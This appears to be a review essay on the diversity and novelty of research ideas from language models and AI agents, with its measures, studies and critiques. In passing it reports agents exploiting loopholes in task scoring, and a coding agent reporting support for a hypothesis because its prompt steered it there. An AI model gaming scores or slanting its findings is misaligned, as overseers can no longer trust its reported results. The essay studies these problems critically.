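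This study and the Stanford study compare very different things, although their results look like opposites. The researchers each wrote down one idea and never saw how it performed. The agents could try something, look at the score and try again, and their result is the best of about 150 attempts. There were only about four human ideas per failure. Chen and colleagues say they don't treat this as a direct comparison, and that picking the highest of many noisy scores exaggerates the agents' result.

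The scoring rule probably widened the gap too. For each test, the team calculated how much of the possible improvement a method achieved:

share of the gap closed = (new score − original score) ÷ (perfect score − original score)

They then combined the tests with a geometric mean, which multiplies the shares together and takes a root. A method that closes 40 percent of the gap on each of three tests scores 40 percent, while one that closes 60 percent on two tests and nothing on the third scores zero, although its ordinary average is also 40 percent. This is a sensible way to reject one-sided methods, but it is hard on people who can't see which test they are failing. A method also scored zero if it damaged the model's general abilities. On three of the seven failures, no human idea that passed this check scored above zero.

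Still, the agents' top method for each of the ten failures also improved results on a test that the agents never saw, so it is unlikely that they had only exploited quirks of the scoring. Most of the authors' affiliations are with Anthropic or its fellowship programme, and the agents ran on an Anthropic model, so an outside replication would be valuable. A fairer comparison would let the researchers see their scores and revise, or count only each agent's first idea.

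The team also gave 30 new runs a human idea as a starting point, and these did no better than 30 runs without one. This is only weak evidence that human ideas are unhelpful, because the agents could drop the idea after a fair try, and agents in both groups had read the same literature.

Success didn't require much originality. On sycophancy, 98 percent of the agents' methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, which builds on a 2023 paper. On power seeking, 95 percent used one existing family of training methods. In two extra experiments, a language-model judge rejected any method it considered too familiar. The winning methods' novelty scores rose from 39 to 64 on sycophancy and from 42 to 66 on power seeking. The human ideas scored 36 and 41. The more novel methods did at least as well on the main tests, but in a separate audit using simulated conversations, the more novel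 method was much better on power seeking and worse on sycophancy. Because there were only two cases and a model judged novelty, these results mainly show that agents can move away from the standard approach when forced to.

### How novel the agents' finished studies are

Chen and colleagues gave their agents a fixed target, but in a much larger project on alphaXiv, a platform for discussing preprints, 936 agents from 35 laboratories chose their own hypotheses within broad themes that people had set. Over 12 weeks between August and November 2026, the agents produced 936 studies, mostly about language models. According to Times Higher Education, 89 percent of the human papers used for comparison introduced a new method, concept or problem setting, but only 20 percent of the agents' papers did.

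That difference is striking, but it matters who decided what counted as new, and Times Higher Education doesn't say whether people or a model sorted the papers. It does say that language models rated the papers' novelty and significance from the text alone. A Russian report on the same study, *Почти тысяча ИИ-агентов за 3 месяца создала научное сообщество с собственным журналом* (2026), adds that two AI judges compared 202 of the agents' papers with similar human ones without knowing which were which.

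| Score from the AI judges, out of 10 | Agents' papers | Human papers |
|---|---|---|
| Experimental rigour | 9.02 | 7.00 |
| Match between claims and evidence | 9.32 | 7.23 |
| Novelty | 7.05 | 7.45 |
| Significance | 7.04 | 7.34 |

A gap of 0.40 points in novelty is hard to reconcile with a difference between 89 and 20 percent. The judges may have underused the lower end of the scale, as Schopf and Färber found with other models, or the yes-or-no classification may have turned many small differences into a large one. Until the sorting procedure is clear, the direction of this result seems safer to rely on than its size.

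The high marks for rigour may also be unreliable. Soha's *Gần 1.000 tác nhân AI cùng tham gia nghiên cứu khoa học* (2026), a Vietnamese news report, states that the main conclusion changed in 77 of 156 cases where serious criticisms led to a check of the code and data. Cases that attract such criticism probably aren't typical, but judges who read only the text would have missed these errors.

The comparison is also uneven because people normally decide whether a study is worth posting, while the agents reported negative findings as often as positive ones. The laboratories also set the budgets, which may be one reason the agents kept to small models and slight variations on existing tests, as a researcher with little money might.

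Other studies with better-documented checks suggest the same conclusion. For *Beyond Final Scores* (2026), researchers reviewed agents' solutions to AI development tasks by hand and accepted only three (1.2 percent) as new approaches. Another 16 exploited loopholes in the scoring. The three new approaches used familiar components in a way that the standard methods for the task didn't suggest. The low rate is unsurprising, though, because a scoring system that rewards performance gives an agent no reason to be original.

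*Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026) removes that restriction by having an agent choose its own questions. The agent completed five papers. AI reviewers found them favourable or borderline for a workshop but too weak for a main conference, and rated their novelty low. The sample is very small, and nobody had checked these reviewers against human decisions.

Weak finished work doesn't always mean that the ideas were weak. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), agents had six days and thousands of dollars to answer the central questions of two unpublished papers. The papers' authors reviewed the results, found no novel contribution in either, and rejected both with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. But according to *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, the project organisers' article in AI as Normal Technology, the agents had proposed directions that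 impressed those reviewers. The agents tested these directions on poor or artificial data, dropped them within the first day and never changed direction again. They left more than half of the budget for model use unspent.

The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach, so blind reviewers might have rated the papers higher. But their account suggests that at least some good ideas were lost after the ideation stage. An agent's finished paper could therefore get a low rating either because good ideas were lost along the way or because the agent had none to begin with. A study could separate the two by having human researchers carry out the agents' abandoned proposals, as the Stanford team did with its proposals.

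## Counting repetition among a model's ideas

Ratings and experiments assess ideas one at a time, so they can't show how many different ideas a model is able to produce. The most direct way to find out is to ask for a large number of ideas and count the repeats. Si and colleagues did this in their 2024 study, as follows:

1. Turn each short seed idea into an embedding. (They used a small embedding model called all-MiniLM-L6-v2.)
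2. Compute its cosine similarity to every earlier idea on the same topic.
3. Call it a duplicate if any of those similarities is above 0.8.
4. Plot the number of distinct ideas so far against the number generated.

The share of new ideas kept falling as the model generated more, so the plot levelled off instead of following the straight diagonal line it would have if every idea were new. Of the 4,000 seed ideas on each topic, only about 200 were distinct, although the prompt included an instruction not to repeat earlier ideas. This limits any system that generates many ideas and picks the best, because most of the extra ideas are repeats.

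The count also depends on the order of the ideas. Suppose three ideas have embeddings that point at 0, 30 and 60 degrees. Neighbouring embeddings have a similarity of 0.87, and the outer two have a similarity of 0.5. If the ideas arrive in that order, the 30-degree idea duplicates the 0-degree one, the 60-degree idea duplicates the 30-degree one, and the count is one. If the 30-degree idea arrives last, the count is two. Comparing each new idea only with those already accepted as distinct would give two for both orders. A study should state which rule it used and repeat the count with the ideas shuffled.

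### How quickly the count levels off

Gupta and Pruthi ran the same system with 500 seed ideas per topic and got 138 distinct ones, or one for every 3.6 seeds. If both results lay on a single curve, the next 3,500 seeds would add only about 60 distinct ideas, or roughly one for every 56 seeds, so eight times the sampling would increase the number of distinct ideas by less than half.

However, the topics in the Stanford run were all about prompting, while those in Gupta and Pruthi's run came from across language technology. A narrow topic probably allows fewer distinct ideas, so 4,000 seeds on Gupta and Pruthi's topics might have produced more than 200. Recording the count throughout a single run on one set of topics would avoid this problem.

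Even a clean curve that levels off doesn't prove that a model has run out of ideas. Each new idea has to differ from all the earlier ones, and there are more of those every time. Suppose that any two ideas on a topic have a probability p of exceeding the threshold, independently of the other pairs. The expected number of distinct ideas after n attempts is then:

(1 − (1 − p)ⁿ) ÷ p

If p is 0.005, or one pair in 200, the formula gives 184 distinct ideas after 500 attempts and 200 after 4,000. The total can never exceed 200. Drawing at random from a box of 200 equally likely ideas gives the same formula, so the curve can't show whether a model has only 200 ideas or endless ideas that the software sometimes counts as matching. The count for people would also level off if their ideas sometimes matched.

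Si and colleagues did not have enough human ideas to show where that plateau would be. Their largest set of human ideas on one topic contained 11 ideas, which form 55 pairs, while 4,000 seeds form about 8 million pairs. If human ideas also matched once in every 200 pairs, a set of 11 would contain no duplicates about three times out of four. A fair comparison would use samples of the same size from both sources, but 11 ideas are too few to measure a low rate of repetition.

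### The threshold and the template

The team set the 0.8 threshold by eye, so the count of 200 depends partly on their judgement. A threshold of 0.75 would have merged the two "quantum" proposals and left fewer distinct ideas, but the paper doesn't report how many fewer. Publishing the count at several thresholds would show how much it depends on this choice. Other teams can't simply reuse 0.8, because different embedding models give different similarities for the same two texts.

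The seed ideas also share a topic and a format, which makes their texts similar even when the methods differ. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, estimated this effect for general chatbot requests, such as writing a metaphor. They had a language model label the core idea of each answer, then measured the similarity between answers to the same request that had different ideas. The median similarity was 0.70, and 20 percent of the pairs exceeded 0.8. When they grouped the answers with a clustering algorithm instead, the median was 0.72 and 32 percent exceeded 0.8.

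These percentages suggest that some of the "duplicates" in the Stanford count may have been different ideas on the same subject. They don't apply directly to that count, because it used another embedding model and a different kind of text.

Writing style seems to matter less. *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity*, by Terwiesch, Ulrich and colleagues, compared product ideas from students and GPT-4, and 80 to 90 percent of the difference in diversity remained after all the ideas were rephrased. A research team could run the same check, but the best way to test a threshold is to have people judge a sample of pairs above and below it, which would show how often the software merges different ideas and how often it misses a repeat.

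### Measures without a threshold

*Average pairwise distance* is the average of (1 − similarity) over all pairs of proposals. It is easy to compute and needs no cut-off, but very different sets can have the same value. Suppose four proposals consist of the invented Echo Check, a renamed copy of it, and two copies of an unrelated idea. The two pairs of copies have a distance of 0 and the other four pairs a distance of 1, so the average is 4 ÷ 6 = 0.67. Four different proposals also average 0.67 if every pair has a similarity of one third, although they contain four ideas instead of two.

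The *Vendi score*, introduced in *The Vendi Score* (2022), estimates the effective number of distinct items in a set. To calculate it, write the similarities in a square table with one row and one column per idea, and divide every entry by the number of ideas, n. Then compute the table's eigenvalues, which measure how much of the set lies along each of n independent directions. They add up to 1, and the score is:

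Vendi score = exp(−Σ λ log λ)

where λ stands for each eigenvalue in turn, and an eigenvalue of 0 adds nothing. The two pairs of copies lie along two directions, with half of the set in each, so the eigenvalues are 1/2, 1/2, 0 and 0, and the score is exactly 2. The four mildly related proposals have eigenvalues of 1/2, 1/6, 1/6 and 1/6, and a score of 3.46.

| Four ideas | Distinct at a threshold of 0.8 | Average pairwise distance | Vendi score |
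|---|---|---|---|
| Four copies of one idea | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Two unrelated ideas, each appearing twice | 2 | 0.67 | 2 |
| Every pair has a similarity of 1/3 | 4 | 0.67 | 3.46 |
| Every pair has a similarity of 0.70 | 4 | 0.30 | 2.18 |
| Four unrelated ideas | 4 | 1 | 4 |

Schaeffer and colleagues measured the similarity between different answers to the same request, and 0.70 was typical. Four ideas with that similarity to one another get a Vendi score of only 2.18, although a reader would count four. The Vendi score therefore needs no arbitrary threshold, but a shared topic and template still lower it. *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings* (2026) notes that the score ranges from 1 to the number of items, so comparisons should also use sets of equal size.

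*Cousins of the Vendi Score* (2023) extends the measure to a family of measures from ecology that differ in how much weight they give to rare and common items. A pool of research ideas with one dominant theme and a few unusual proposals scores low on a measure that emphasises common items, even though those few proposals may be the ones worth having.

### Comparing models

In an early comparison, *Can Large Language Models Unlock Novel Scientific Research Ideas?* (Kumar, Ghosal and colleagues, 2024) gave four models papers from computer science, economics, medicine, chemistry and physics, with the passages about future work removed, and asked for new research ideas. Claude-2's ideas were more diverse than those of GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Gemini 1.0, measured by average pairwise distance. But the study only compared ideas within the list for each paper, and a model can avoid repeating itself in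 a short list while still producing much the same list every time. All four models are also long out of date.

Much of the later evidence comes from ideas other than research ideas. Terwiesch and colleagues used average pairwise distance to compare students' product ideas with 100 from each of several models. This table shows some of the results.

| Source | Release | Diversity |
|---|---|---|
| Students | – | 0.773 |
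| GPT-4 Turbo | April 2024 | 0.756 |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | February 2025 | 0.752 |
| DeepSeek R1 | January 2025 | 0.752 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 0.682 |
| GPT-4o | August 2024 | 0.679 |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 0.585 |
| o3-mini | January 2025 | 0.495 |

Most later models were more diverse than the 2023 version of GPT-4, but diversity did not improve steadily. One of the newest, o3-mini, did worst because it kept proposing desk organisers. Three models were clearly more diverse than the Claude model, which the Stanford system used, so another model might have produced more than 200 distinct research ideas per topic. However, a ranking for student products may not hold for research. Even the newest model in this comparison is more than a year and a half old.

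The sampling method made a bigger difference than most changes of model. GPT-4o scored 0.679 when it wrote its ideas in long lists but only 0.452 when each idea came from a separate session. When writing a list, the model has its earlier ideas in context. *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026) also reports that separate model sessions tend to produce less diverse ideas than separate people do. When many researchers in a field each ask a chatbot for one idea, the ideas come from separate sessions, so a study that measures diversity within a single list will probably underestimate how much they overlap.

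The results of Terwiesch and colleagues also allow a rough estimate of how much different models repeat one another. A mixed set, with 25 ideas each from GPT-4 Turbo, Gemini, DeepSeek R1 and Claude, scored 0.763. Given the four models' own scores, two ideas from different models must have been about 0.77 apart on average, compared with 0.74 for two from the same model and about 0.77 for two student ideas. For these products, the models didn't overlap with one another noticeably more than the students did.

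### The "Artificial Hivemind"

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, reached a much more pessimistic conclusion about general requests. They had each of 25 models respond 50 times to 100 open-ended requests from real chatbot conversations, such as writing a motto or describing a line of phone cases. In 79 percent of the model-request combinations, the answers had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers from different models were also alike, with average similarities between 0.71 and 0.82 across pairs of models. Two versions of Alibaba's Qwen produced the same motto word for word.

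Jiang and colleagues used randomly paired answers as a baseline, and these had similarities of 0.1 to 0.2. Most of those pairs answer different requests, so they would have little in common however original the models were. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge in the revised paper that this isn't a matched baseline. An average similarity of 0.71 between two models is unremarkable compared with the 0.70 to 0.72 that Schaeffer and colleagues found between different ideas answering the same request.

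Some of the repetition is still real. With one sampling method that Jiang and colleagues tried, 61 percent of answers to the same request had a similarity above 0.8. That is two to three times the rate that Schaeffer and colleagues found for pairs with different ideas.

Jiang and colleagues also looked at the 50 most similar answers to each request and found that they came from about eight models on average. If each model always wrote in its own distinct way, all 50 would come from one model. If the models were indistinguishable, Schaeffer and colleagues calculate that the 50 would come from about 22 models. Nobody has made the same measurement with answers from 25 different people.

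Collecting human answers for comparison is also becoming difficult. Schaeffer and colleagues ran a small pilot with paid online volunteers but suspected that language models had written most of the responses, so they didn't use them.

They did test 15 more recent models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI on metaphors about 12 topics. Answers from the same model had an average similarity of 0.805, in line with the earlier result. The requests and models differed, so the comparison is imprecise, but it gives no sign that newer models repeat themselves less.

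When the topic was time, 80.5 percent of the answers compared it to a river. Schaeffer and colleagues calculated an effective number of metaphors, using a formula like the Vendi score's that replaces the eigenvalues with each metaphor's share. The result was 6.23, or 1.86 when they excluded answers that listed several metaphors. Time as a river is one of the oldest human metaphors, so models may repeat it partly because people do. Similarly, some repetition among research ideas may come from approaches already common in the literature.

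### Why models repeat themselves

The main suspected cause is *post-training*, which shapes how a model answers after it has learned to predict text. It usually starts with *supervised fine-tuning*, in which the model imitates good example answers. *Preference optimisation* then makes the model more likely to give the kind of answer people prefer, and many models also go through reinforcement learning.

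The most direct test is to compare models before and after this training, as Peter, Simperl and Devlin (2026) did in *Narrowing the Horizon* for eight families of openly available models. They asked for the best solution to the climate crisis in 64 wordings and collected 50 answers to each. Models without post-training often add irrelevant text, which could look like diversity, so the team compared only the relevant keywords in each answer.

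The keywords were less diverse after post-training, even when the two versions were about the same size. Renewable energy came up much more often, while alternative economic systems nearly disappeared. In a second test on poverty and homelessness, the average distance fell from 0.71 to 0.59. But the post-trained models in that test were also larger, and larger models had produced less diverse output in the climate test, so size may explain part of the drop.

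Other studies try to find which stage of training reduces diversity. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) summarises work by Liu, who found that supervised fine-tuning preserved diversity and preference optimisation reduced it. After post-training, models' answers to a question all had the same meaning for between 40 and 79 percent of the questions in TruthfulQA, a test of whether models answer truthfully. This is limited evidence of lost diversity, because a factual question may have only one correct answer.

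*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) suggests that the training data matter as well as the method. It studies Olmo 3, whose developers published the data and versions of the model from every stage. Two variants went through the same sequence of methods with different data, and their diversity changed in different ways. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that supervised fine-tuning can leave a model either less or more diverse than its target, so post-training doesn't necessarily narrow a model's ideas.

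Human preferences could cause the narrowing. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse* cites evidence that human raters tend to favour the more typical of two answers, even when both are equally correct. Suppose a model proposes three equally good ideas 50, 30 and 20 percent of the time, and training squares each share because raters prefer what is familiar. After rescaling to total 100 percent, the shares are about 66, 24 and 11 percent, and the effective number of ideas has fallen from 2.8 to about 2.3. More raters wouldn't help, because they would share this preference.

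*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that the narrowing can occur even without biased raters. Maximising the average reward doesn't favour keeping several equally good answers over keeping just one, and answers that are already common get more chances to earn a reward. This fits the experiment in which Si and colleagues rewarded a model for research ideas that worked, and two simple changes came to dominate its proposals. It is the closest evidence for research ideas, but the safe ideas also earned higher rewards on average, so the experiment doesn't isolate this effect.

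*Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* describes how Hamilton and Mimno traced one model's habit of writing about a character called Elias and a lighthouse to 3,053 stories in its post-training data. Nobody has traced a repeated research idea, such as "fractal" or "quantum" prompting, to its source in this way.

Some narrowing may happen before post-training. Rios-Sialer (2026), in *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs*, points to gaps in the original training data and to models' tendency to exaggerate whatever is most common in it. Jiang and colleagues suggest that different companies' models may be alike because they share training data or are trained on other models' output. They didn't test this, and companies keep most of the relevant details secret.

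The prompt may also contribute to the repetition. The Stanford system drew its worked examples from the same six papers and its background reading from the same top 20 papers on each topic, which could have steered thousands of ideas in similar directions. But when Terwiesch and colleagues added examples to the prompt for product ideas, GPT-4's diversity fell only slightly, from 0.585 to 0.572. Temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model chooses words, also seems to have a limited effect. Raising it from 0 to 1 increased GPT-4o's diversity from 0.618 to 0.679, still well below the students' 0.773.

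Most of this evidence concerns products, stories and general questions, so it remains uncertain how much post-training matters for research ideas. A team could test this directly with the published stages of Olmo 3 by generating several thousand research ideas at each stage with the same prompt, having people check a sample of the pairs, and seeing at which stage the number of distinct ideas falls.

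## Comparing the range of model ideas with the range of human ideas

Counting repeats shows how many different ideas a model produces, but not whether they differ in kind. They could all follow one recipe, such as combining two published methods. *Measuring the Gap* (Chen and colleagues, July 2026) looked for such recipes by sorting human and model ideas into kinds and comparing the share of each. About an eighth of the human ideas were based on connecting separate lines of work, compared with roughly half or more of each model's ideas.

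### Giving people and models the same starting point

The comparison starts from 11,683 published papers. Of these, 5,994 come from three machine-learning conferences between 2023 and 2026, and 5,689 from *Nature Communications*, a journal that covers all the natural sciences, between 2023 and 2025. It works as follows:

1. A language model extracts the main idea of each paper and rewrites it as a short proposal with a motivation and a method. This counts as the human idea.
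2. A model picks out the 4 to 8 earlier papers that most likely led to the idea. Its instructions tell it to leave out textbook works, and any paper without which the authors would probably have had the same idea anyway.
3. Nine models each read the titles and abstracts of those earlier papers and propose one new idea in the same two-part format.
4. GPT-5.4-mini gives every idea, human or model, one main label for why the study is needed and one for how it contributes.

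Chen and colleagues based the labels on American funding agencies' guidance for grant applicants, then refined them on 150 papers.

| Why the study is needed | How it contributes |
|---|---|
| Separate lines of work could be connected | Synthesis: it combines or reconciles them |
| Nobody can explain something | It develops a formal theory or definition |
| Evidence or measurements are missing | It measures or maps something systematically |
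| Earlier work makes assumptions that are too narrow | It extends a method to broader conditions |
| Existing methods are unreliable or risky | It makes them more robust |
| Cost, time or data limit progress | It searches for a better or cheaper solution |
| Findings conflict or seem paradoxical | It builds a tool, material or system |

A research proposal can combine any motivation with any type of contribution. For example, the hypothetical Echo Check proposal is motivated by the risk that models make up facts, and its contribution is to make them more reliable. A proposal to merge Echo Check with a document-search method because nobody has linked the two would be motivated by the separation between two lines of work, and its contribution would be a synthesis.

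Each model reads the papers behind a particular human idea, so the model and human ideas cover roughly the same topics. This makes the comparison cleaner, but the results don't show which topics a model would choose on its own.

### Total variation distance and normalized entropy

Once every idea has a label, the remaining questions are how much a model's mix of labels differs from the human mix and how varied each mix is.

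*Total variation distance* measures the difference:

total variation distance = ½ × the sum, over all kinds, of |human share − model share|

The total variation distance between a model's mix of ideas and the human mix is the share of the model's ideas that would have to change kind for the two mixes to match. It is 0 when the mixes are identical and 1 when they have no kinds in common.

*Normalized entropy* measures how evenly one source spreads its ideas:

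normalized entropy = −Σ p log p ÷ log(number of kinds)

where p stands for the share of each kind in turn. It is 0 if all the ideas are of one kind and 1 if every kind is equally common.

Suppose that people and two models each produce eight ideas, which fall into four kinds.

| Source | Connect | Explain | Measure | Reduce risk | Distance from human mix | Normalized entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
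| People | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 | – | 0.875 |
| Model A | 4 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.875 |
| Model B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8 | 0.5 | 0 |

Model A's counts differ from the human ones by 3, 1, 1 and 3, a total of 8. Dividing this total by the eight ideas and halving the result gives 0.5, so four of the model's eight ideas would have to change kind to match the human counts. Its shares are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8. With logarithms to base 2, the numerator of the entropy formula is 0.5 + 0.5 + 0.375 + 0.375 = 1.75, and dividing by log 4 = 2 gives 0.875.

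The two models are equally far from the human mix of ideas, but Model A's ideas are exactly as varied as people's and Model B's aren't varied at all. A large distance therefore doesn't show that a model's ideas are narrow, so a study needs to measure both distance and variety.

### Models favour connecting and combining

| Share of ideas | Human papers | Range across nine models |
|---|---|---|
| **Connecting separate lines of work is the reason for the study** | | |
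| All papers | 12.1% | 47.1–64.2% |
| Machine learning | 14.0% | 58.7–82.3% |
| *Nature Communications* | 10.2% | 24.3–54.2% |
| **Synthesis is the main contribution** | | |
| All papers | 5.1% | 22.5–38.7% |
| Machine learning | 6.6% | 35.5–59.9% |
| *Nature Communications* | 3.4% | 8.8–19.5% |

With more than 11,000 ideas per source, chance can't explain differences this large. The models' ideas were also less varied. The normalized entropy of the reasons was 0.926 for people and between 0.550 and 0.758 for the models. These figures correspond to an effective number of about 6.1 reasons, out of seven, for people and between 2.9 and 4.4 for the models.

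The gap was smaller for contributions, where the effective number of kinds was 6.0 for people and 4.1 to 5.5 for the models. Synthesis wasn't always the most common contribution either. A third of the ideas from DeepSeek-V4-Flash proposed building a tool or system, and 22.5 percent proposed a synthesis. It is therefore fair to say that models mostly combine things when they justify a study, but less so when describing what they propose to do.

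The results also differ greatly between fields, which the averages don't show. In natural science, the human papers were less varied, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's contributions were nearly as varied (an effective 4.2 kinds compared with 4.7). Most of the evidence that models produce a narrow range of ideas comes from machine learning.

Chen and colleagues compared ideas from two of the models, Qwen3-8B and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, with human ideas by reducing each idea to one sentence and recording its main verb. The verb was "integrate" in 34.2 percent of the model ideas and 2.35 percent of the human ones. It was "replace" in 0.92 percent of the model ideas and 9.13 percent of the human ones. A typical human paper in this group changes one part of an existing method, while a typical model proposal joins two methods.

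A model's ideas can be precise even when their mix is narrow. GPT-5.4-mini also rated how precisely each idea identified an obstacle, from 0 to 3. Claude Sonnet 4.6's ideas averaged 2.60, slightly above the 2.56 average for human ideas, although 47 percent of them were based on connecting separate work.

### Fuller context and longer reasoning

The models may have combined papers because the short abstracts contained too little information about each one. To test this, Chen and colleagues had two models read the full text of the earlier papers for 1,000 cases, summarise it, and generate ideas from their own summaries. The share of ideas that connected separate work rose from 45.6 to 55.1 percent for Qwen3-8B and from 48.9 to 52.1 percent for DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

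However, the summaries covered each paper's motivation, method and main insight. They may well have left out the limitations and failed attempts that would suggest another kind of study. The test shows that longer summaries of this type don't help, but it doesn't show whether full papers would.

Reasoning mode, in which a model works through a problem in writing before it answers, widened the gap in both models tested. The share of connecting ideas rose from 49.7 to 71.1 percent for Qwen3-8B and from 52.2 to 59.1 percent for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and syntheses also became more common. GPT-5.4-mini flagged fewer of Qwen's ideas as superficial combinations (11.0 percent, down from 20.6). Reasoning seems to have improved the combinations without leading the model to other kinds of ideas. Two models are too few to generalise from, particularly since one is a small model from 2025.

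### Two models compared with one human idea

Ideas from different models may also resemble one another. Chen and colleagues turned the ideas into embeddings and compared those that started from the same earlier papers. Ideas from Qwen3-8B and DeepSeek-V4-Flash had an average cosine similarity of 0.83 to each other. Their similarity to the human ideas was lower, at 0.72 for Qwen3-8B and 0.78 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

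This fits the claim that models converge, but it is weaker evidence than it looks. DeepSeek's ideas were only 0.05 closer to Qwen's than to the human ideas, which is less than the difference between the two models' similarities to the human ideas. Both models also followed the same prompt, while the human text came from a different one. More importantly, there was no second set of human ideas for comparison. Two research groups starting from the same six papers might also produce ideas more similar to each other's than to a model's. When Terwiesch, Ulrich and colleagues compared many human ideas for student products with models' ideas, models from different companies overlapped about as much as students did.

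### What else could produce the gap

As in *IdeaTaste*, the human ideas come from finished papers, while nobody selected the model ideas for quality. If researchers also start with many plans to combine things but drop most of them, published papers would make human ideas look more varied than they are when researchers first think of them.

If researchers' first ideas included the same share of connecting ideas as those of the model with the lowest share, 47.1 percent, selection could reduce that to 12.1 percent of published papers only if other kinds of ideas were roughly 6.5 times as likely as connecting ideas to be published. The figure is about 8.7 in machine learning and only about 2.8 in *Nature Communications*. People drop most of their ideas, so a factor of 2.8 seems quite possible. A factor of 8.7 is harder to believe, so selection probably doesn't explain the whole gap in machine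 learning.

The wording of the proposals is a more serious concern. The model that extracted the human ideas had to find each paper's innovation, its departure from earlier work and its key insight, so its summaries naturally focus on one specific change. The prompt for the nine models described them as "skilled at synthesizing ideas" and said that the motivation should "synthesize" the research gap. A label such as "connects separate lines of work" may partly reflect this difference in instructions.

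Chen and colleagues anticipated part of the problem and repeated the test on two models without the word "synthesize". Qwen3-8B's share of connecting ideas fell from 49.7 to 44.9 percent, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash's rose from 52.2 to 54.5 percent, so the word matters little. But the new prompt still gave the models a handful of papers and asked for one idea based only on them. Many people would respond to that request by connecting the papers. The original authors never received such a request, and they could draw on failed experiments, colleagues and equipment that the models had no access to.

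One of the study's own measurements adds to this doubt. Measured by embeddings, the human ideas were more evenly similar to all of the earlier papers than the models' ideas were, as we would expect of ideas that combine several sources. This evidence is partly circular, because a model had picked those papers for having shaped the human idea. Still, it suggests that people combine earlier work more often than the labels indicate, and that the extracted summaries leave this out.

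The check on the labels was also lenient. Two of the authors agreed closely with GPT-5.4-mini (kappas of 0.84 and 0.81 for the two sets of labels), but they saw its labels before judging whether they were acceptable, and it is easier to accept a reasonable label than to arrive at the same one independently. The team had also used the same 150 papers to refine the categories. GPT-5.4-mini was one of the nine models, but this doesn't seem to have biased the labels in its favour, since its reasons were the second furthest from the human mix.

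The human ideas come from thousands of research groups, while each model is a single source. A physicist who always looks for contradictions and a chemist who always builds instruments each have a narrow range, but together their ideas look varied. The study therefore can't show that a model has a narrower range than an individual scientist, only that it has a narrower range than the published work of a whole field. That is the relevant comparison if many people rely on the same few models. Using several models wouldn't widen the range much, because all nine had a share of connecting ideas between 47.1 and 64.2 percent, and any mixture of them would too.

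The direction of the result is convincing for machine learning, where the gap is very large and appears in every model, but the exact percentages depend on the prompts and on how publication filters human ideas. A good next step would be to label unfiltered human proposals. The Stanford team's 49 commissioned ideas would be enough for a first test. About six would connect separate work if their writers resembled published authors, and 23 or more would if they resembled the models.

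### A detector that reads ideas

If models have different ideas from people, software should be able to tell the two apart without seeing the wording. Rajendhran, Choi and colleagues (2026) built a detector to do this in *IdeaLens*. A language model first turns a document into an outline that gives each item a role, such as "evaluation", and a short description of the content. The team trained the detector on a million outlines of web documents, after paraphrasing them to remove the original wording, and took the labels from Pangram, a commercial detector of AI-written text.

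To test IdeaLens, the team had models write documents from increasingly detailed human plans. When the model received only a topic, IdeaLens flagged 94.9 percent of the documents as containing AI ideas. When it received a full human outline, IdeaLens flagged 6.8 percent, while Pangram still flagged 92.4 percent because a model had written the words. In the opposite test, 17 computer scientists wrote 50 stories from outlines of AI-generated stories. IdeaLens flagged 68 percent of these and Pangram flagged 8 percent.

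This is good evidence that model ideas differ from human ones in substance. According to Rajendhran and colleagues, the detector associates AI with details that would fit any similar subject and with claims that leave out drawbacks. One human reviewer, for instance, noted that a camera's battery hatch can't be reached when the camera is on a tripod. An AI review of a speaker praised its "premium audio fidelity".

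But model ideas can differ detectably from human ideas without covering a narrow range, as Model A in the example shows. The detector also learned mostly from web documents, where people can report their own experiences but a model has to invent something. Research proposals give writers fewer chances to report such experiences. Using only the documents' structural roles, the detector ranked a random AI document above a random human one only about 60 percent of the time, compared with over 99 percent using the content. The claim that models prefer certain kinds of research idea therefore needs separate evidence, and IdeaLens supports it only indirectly.

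### Coding agents that vary their methods

Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026) reached the opposite conclusion about variety in a study of data analysis, *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*. They asked two coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, whether immigration reduces public support for social policy, a question that 73 human teams had already studied with the same data. Each agent worked through the task 20 times, with no memory of earlier runs, and the researchers compared the results with those of 20 of the human teams.

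The human teams ran an average of 15.9 statistical analyses, compared with 17.9 for Codex and 52.9 for Claude Code. None of the agents' analyses exactly matched a human one in choices such as outcome, countries and statistical method. Alizadeh and colleagues conclude that Codex's methods were as diverse as people's and Claude Code's were more diverse.

The result is a reason not to assume that models always converge, but it concerns a much later stage of research, after someone else had supplied the question and the hypothesis. An agent could also try dozens of variations in one run, while the models in *Measuring the Gap* had one chance to propose something. The number of analyses is a poor measure of variety, because 50 analyses may differ only in small details.

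Some details suggest that the agents were more uniform than the headline result implies. Codex used the same type of regression in 95 percent of its runs. The agents' plans each included 14 to 21 analyses, while the human teams' plans included 4 to 21. Both agents also seem to have varied less than people did in which survey questions they combined into a scale. The agents apparently approached the task in a similar way each time but varied the many small choices within an analysis.

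Varied methods didn't stop the prompt from changing the conclusions either. When the researchers told Claude Code to look for results that supported the hypothesis, it reported support in 90 percent of its runs, up from 10 percent, although its estimates hardly changed.

### When many scientists use the same models

People who consult the same model may come up with the same ideas. Mezha's *Вплив ChatGPT на креативність*, a Ukrainian news report, describes a brainstorming experiment in which several people who used ChatGPT to invent a toy independently came up with the name "Build-a-Breeze Castle".

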